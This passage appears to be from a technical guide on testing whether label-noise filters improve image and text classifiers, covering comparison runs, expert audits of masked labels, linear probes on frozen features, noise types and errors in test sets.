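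This analysis supports first checking the answer keys for problems where the model sometimes matches the key but more often gives a different answer. Many of these keys will be correct, because a model that is still learning a hard problem shows the same pattern, so someone has to work through the solution before changing or dropping a key. The analysis covers a single problem with exact gradients. In a real network, training on one problem also affects the answers to others, and a wrong key that seems harmless at first can start to matter if the model begins to give the answer that the key rewards.

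## Testing whether the filter helped

A filter can remove thousands of wrong labels without improving the model. It can also raise a test score while making the model worse, if the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. A fair test therefore needs comparison runs, human checks of both the labels the filter kept and those it removed, and a test set labelled by experts.

### The runs to compare

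1. Train on all the examples.
2. Train with the mask.
3. Train with the same number of examples left out at random. If the mask acts at every step, this run drops as many random examples from each batch as the mask did.
4. Have people check a random sample of the masked examples and another of the unmasked ones.
5. Report the mask's precision and recall, and the model's accuracy for each class and important subgroup.
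6. Repeat the three runs with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data.

The random run separates the effect of removing particular examples from the effect of training on fewer. Random removal made little difference in Li and colleagues' retraining experiments, but it may matter more in a small data set. If the mask removes examples mostly from a few classes, another run should remove the same number of random examples from each of those classes, because a change in class balance can affect accuracy by itself.

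Using the same seeds for all three runs makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the mask changes accuracy by 0.9, 0.2, 1.1, −0.1 and 0.6 points across five seeds. The average gain is 0.54 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 1.15, so the mask may have done nothing. With ten seeds and the same average and spread, the interval would run from 0.19 to 0.89.

More seeds do not remove the uncertainty from a small test set. If a class has 50 test examples and the model gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. A drop of five points in that class could easily be chance.

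### An audit of 200 examples

Suppose a mask removes 2,000 of 50,000 training examples. A random sample of 200 from the whole data set would contain only about eight masked examples, so the practitioner draws 100 from each group. An expert checks them without knowing which are which:

| | Masked | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 2,000 | 48,000 |
| Checked | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong labels in the sample | 70 | 3 |
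| Estimated wrong labels in the group | 1,400 | 1,440 |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1,200 to 1,580 | 300 to 4,090 |

The estimated precision is 70%, with an interval from 60% to 79%. The estimated recall is 1,400 out of 2,840, or 49%, but this is much less certain because the estimate of errors among the 48,000 unmasked labels is based on only three errors in a sample of 100. Even if precision were exactly 70%, recall could be anywhere from 26% to 82%. If the expert checked 1,000 unmasked examples and found 30 errors, that range would narrow to between 41% and 59%.

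Each subgroup needs its own sample. If ten of the 100 masked examples come from a rare class and two of those ten have wrong labels, precision for that class could be as low as 3% or as high as 56%.

Many studies check only the flagged labels, which measures precision but not recall, as Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) point out in *AQuA*. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) includes an expert review of both flagged and unflagged labels. Confident learning had flagged about 11% of ImageNet's validation images. Experts reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from each class where possible, and found that 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones were wrong.

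Because the unflagged group was much larger, these figures imply that the flags caught only about 24% of the errors. Many of the errors were on pictures that showed two of the classes. If only labels for which the experts preferred the model's suggested replacement count as errors, precision falls to 18% and recall rises to about 40%.

### The case for training on every label

Filtering may be unnecessary. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) argue in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* that ignoring the noise is close to the best any method can do with noisy labels alone.

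Their argument compares two sets of probabilities for each input. As before, $p_k$ is the probability that the true class is $k$, and $q_k$ is the probability that the recorded label is $k$. The *relative signal strength* measures how clearly the recorded labels point to the right answer:

$$M = \min_{j}\ \frac{\max_i q_i - q_j}{\max_i p_i - p_j}$$

Here $0/0$ counts as infinite. If an input certainly belongs to the second of three classes and its recorded labels have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, then $M = 0.6-0.3 = 0.3$. If the most common recorded label is wrong, $M$ is zero.

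Now suppose $M$ is above some value $\kappa$ for all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The excess error is how far a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. With $n$ training examples and $K$ classes, the theorem gives two limits on the worst case:

$$\text{any method:}\quad \text{excess error} \ \ge\ \frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \frac{c_1}{\kappa\sqrt{n}}$$

$$\text{ignoring the noise:}\quad \text{excess error} \ \le\ \varepsilon + \frac{c_2}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

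The $c$ terms are constants, apart from logarithmic factors in the second limit, and $V$ measures how flexible the classifier is. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the first terms are 4.5% and 5%, so no method can guarantee a much better result than ignoring the noise does. Where the signal is weak but still points to the right class, noise acts like a shortage of data. Halving $\kappa$ has the same effect on the second term as cutting the number of examples to a quarter.

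The first term disappears if the most common recorded label matches the most probable true class for every input. When each input has one certain true class, the correct label only has to be more common than each wrong one, as in Drory and colleagues' experiments. When an input is ambiguous, less noise can change which label is most common. If an animal is a cat with probability 0.51 and a dog with 0.49, and annotators mislabel 5% of cats as dogs but no dogs as cats, "dog" becomes the more common label. The noise has to be symmetric to rule this out for every possible input, although its rate may vary between inputs.

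The theorem concerns the worst case, so a filter can still do better on a particular data set. It doesn't cover methods that use additional information, such as expert-checked labels or a reference model from outside. It is also uninformative about a network flexible enough to memorise its training data, because $V$ is then very large.

#### A linear classifier on frozen features

Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend training only a linear classifier on the noisy labels. A network already trained without labels turns each image into a list of features. This network stays frozen while the classifier learns to predict the recorded labels from those features.

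They tested this on the crowd workers' labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Each CIFAR-10 photograph has three such labels. One version uses the majority label, three use one label each, and the "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever any of the three is wrong. The table compares test accuracy with that of ProMix, a leading method that looks for correctly labelled examples:

| Labels | ProMix | Linear classifier, features from CIFAR images alone | Linear classifier, DINOv2 features |
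|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority | 97.7% | 91.8% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, one label | 97.4% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 96.3% | 87.8% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 73.8% | 58.0% | 83.2% |

DINOv2 is a vision model that learned from many unlabelled images. With features learned from the CIFAR images alone, the same simple classifier did far worse than ProMix, so DINOv2's features account for much of the success. The results show that good features can matter more than a filter, but they don't show that a filter is useless once those features are available.

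A fairer comparison keeps the DINOv2 features fixed and changes only the training method. In that comparison, noise-resistant losses and early-learning regularisation raised or lowered accuracy by at most about one point. Zhu and colleagues didn't try a mask, but it could have improved accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10N. With the "worst" labels, they estimate that the most common recorded label was wrong for only about 4% of images, although 40% of the individual labels were wrong.

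Freezing the features was essential. Fine-tuning a smaller version of DINOv2 on the "worst" labels lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 67.4%. The same fine-tuning on correct labels raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%.

#### What later work has added

Even a linear classifier can overfit wrong labels. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026), Wang and Zhang trained one on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images with 1,280 frozen features each, after changing 40% of the labels at random. With default settings, it was 50.2% accurate. A stronger penalty on large weights, chosen using 1,000 correctly labelled images, raised accuracy to 85.9%. Keeping only the few dozen directions in which the features varied most did nearly as well, which suggests that the classifier had used the remaining directions to memorise errors.

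Almost any filter will look good against a poorly tuned baseline, so the run on all the data should get as much tuning as the run with the mask. When a suitable pretrained model exists, a tuned linear classifier on its features can be a fourth run that takes little compute.

Pretraining and filtering can also work together. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that pretraining on a noisy data set's images, without their labels, improved accuracy and the detection of label errors. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) trained classifiers on a network's intermediate features and tested them on a different kind of data from the training set. Accuracy was 83.2% with all the noisy labels and 85.2% when the method treated suspect examples as unlabelled. That method still uses the suspect examples' inputs, so the gain may not carry over to a mask.

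### How the choice of noise decides the result

Results can depend on the kind of label error, even at the same noise rate. With about 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the linear classifier with DINOv2 features was 99.1% accurate when the errors were random, 95.7% with the "worst" human labels and 93.4% with artificial errors that depended on the image. When the image-dependent errors rose to 50% of labels, accuracy fell to 74.7%.

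In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) created data sets with different rates of real label errors from the web. They searched for images using class names and similar pictures, then had three to five people judge whether each label was correct, collecting about 800,000 judgements of 212,588 images. They used the mislabelled images to replace between 5% and 80% of the training images in two data sets, and made matching versions with random errors.

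*Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020) reports that a network trained to recognise car models was 66% accurate with 60% web noise but only 9% accurate with 60% random noise. Both training sets had roughly 17 correctly labelled images per class, so the mislabelled images caused the difference. Mislabelled web images tend to resemble the class they are assigned to, and many belong to no class in the task. For example, labelling a fly "ladybug" does little harm if the model never has to recognise flies.

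Web noise was less harmful, but existing methods were less effective against it. On the car images, the networks did not clearly learn correct patterns before fitting the errors, so stopping early might not help. A mask that relies on early disagreement could fail for the same reason.

Realistic label errors can do more harm than random ones. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, used mistakes that crowd workers had made, such as confusing the noun "advice" with the verb "advise". Language models learned to reproduce such mistakes when only 5% to 15% of the labels were wrong, but were robust to random errors.

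A practitioner should therefore test a filter on real labels and on more than one kind of artificial error. The degraded images that Islam and colleagues used can help, because if the classifiers labelled every original image correctly, their new mistakes must come from the damage.

#### A benchmark of error detectors

The AQuA benchmark tests four methods of finding label errors on images, text, tables and time series. Goswami and colleagues added four kinds of label noise at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%, removed the flagged examples and trained new models. Three of the methods made no significant overall difference to the new models' performance, and the fourth, confident learning, made it worse.

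This result may be weaker evidence against filtering than it looks, because the detection scores suggest that one detector may have flagged very few labels. The benchmark uses a weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for wrong and correct labels according to how common each is. A detector that flags nothing scores 97%, 85% and 45% at the three noise rates, for an average of 75.8%. The detector that ranks labels by their average lead over the best other class scored between 73.3% and 76.0% with random errors on all 16 data sets in the results. If it did flag very few labels, removing those examples could hardly have changed the models.

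Confident learning seems to have had the opposite problem. On CIFAR-10 with no added errors, removing the examples it flagged lowered the new models' score from 74.3% to 46.0%. Li and colleagues found that confident learning worked well with much stronger image classifiers, so weak predictions are a likely cause of the drop. The benchmark is good evidence that an untuned detector can do harm, but weaker evidence that removing wrong labels doesn't help.

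The effect also depended on the type of noise. On film reviews, the detector that compares each label with those of similar examples raised the new models' score from 74.9% to 80.6% under asymmetric noise, but lowered it slightly, from 65.3% to 64.5%, when the errors depended on the text.

### When the test labels are wrong

Predictable errors in a test set can make the worse model score higher. Suppose the training and test labels are wrong in the same way for 5% of inputs. One model learns this error and gets 90% of the other inputs right. A second model gets all of that 5% right and 92% of the others. The first model scores higher on the test labels, 90.5% to 87.4%, even though its accuracy on the correct labels is only 85.5%, compared with 92.4% for the second. A mask that removes the few correct labels in such a group would help produce the first model, and the test would show this as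 an improvement.

Label errors in test sets are common enough to matter. Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to find suspect labels in ten widely used test sets, then had crowd workers check them. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average, with rates ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10% for a collection of drawings.

They then compared 34 ImageNet models. Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking, but among the images whose labels the workers corrected, the order almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, matched the original wrong labels most often and came 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. If these mislabeled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 overall.

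This reversal is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts the wrong label can't also predict the corrected one. The selection of images may also have contributed, because a ResNet-50 suggested the corrections, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 did best on them. Still, the results fit the idea that larger models learn the annotators' predictable errors more closely.

Errors in a validation set can also lead a practitioner to choose the wrong settings. Chong and colleagues trained 25 models on film reviews with 5% of the labels wrong. The model that scored best on the noisy validation labels was 94.2% accurate on the test set, while the one that scored best on correct validation labels was 95.8% accurate. Choosing a mask's thresholds on noisy labels carries the same risk.

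To compare two models, experts need to check only the test labels of examples on which the models disagree. When both models give the same answer, the label cannot affect the difference between their accuracies. If the models disagree on 400 of 10,000 examples, checking them takes about seven and a half hours at 67 seconds each, the average time in the ImageNet review. This gives the difference between the two accuracies but not the accuracy of either model.

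### People hidden by the average

Overall accuracy can rise while a filter destroys performance on a small class, as in the medical benchmark. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which individuals get wrong predictions. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* using a measure they call *regret*, which counts the people whose recorded labels are misleading about whether the model made a mistake.

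With two classes, a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like a mistake and a mistake look correct. The expected share of people whose predictions are misjudged in this way, called regret, is therefore the share of labels that are wrong, however good the model is. In one experiment, Nagaraj and colleagues predicted death from the records of 20,334 patients after changing 40% of the positive labels to negative. Correcting for the known noise rates lowered the true error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%, but regret stayed at 19.5%.

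Regret thus limits what anyone can verify from noisy labels, and better training can't reduce it. The share of patients whose wrong predictions looked correct is arguably a better measure of danger, and it fell from 17.3% to 5.8%. These patients are the most worrying because a doctor can't tell from the data that their predictions are wrong.

To find the people most at risk, the method repeatedly changes labels at random according to the estimated noise rates and trains a new model on each version. It then counts how often the model's prediction for each person conflicts with the label in that version. On data about patients with shock, with 40% of the positive labels changed, dropping the 20% of training examples with the most conflicts gave a test error 14.9% lower than a baseline approach. The method needs reliable noise rates and many training runs, so it suits small models best.

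A check that takes less work is to count how many people get a different prediction when the seed changes. Two runs with the mask can both be 90% accurate but make errors on different people.

### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The mask does no better than random removal | The flags are mostly false, or the errors do little harm | Precision in the audit |
| The mask removes almost nothing | The model has memorised the errors or learned them as a pattern, or the thresholds are too strict | An earlier checkpoint and labels that nobody disputes |
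| The number of masked examples keeps growing | The model is becoming overconfident, and masking reinforces its mistakes | Examples it has masked in every epoch |
| One class loses far more examples than the others | The class is rare, or annotators share a mistake about it | A sample from that class, with an expert |
| Overall accuracy rises but a small class gets worse | The mask is removing hard correct examples | The correct labels it removes from that class |
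| Accuracy rises on the original test labels but falls on expert-checked ones | Training and test labels share a predictable error | Test examples on which the models disagree |
| The filter works on random errors but not on real labels | Real errors resemble the class they are assigned to | Recall on errors that people have confirmed |
| The gain disappears after tuning the ordinary run | The mask was making up for weak regularisation | A tuned linear classifier on frozen features |
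| Different seeds mask very different examples | The thresholds are close to many borderline cases, or the model has not learned the task | Agreement between seeds after a longer warm-up |
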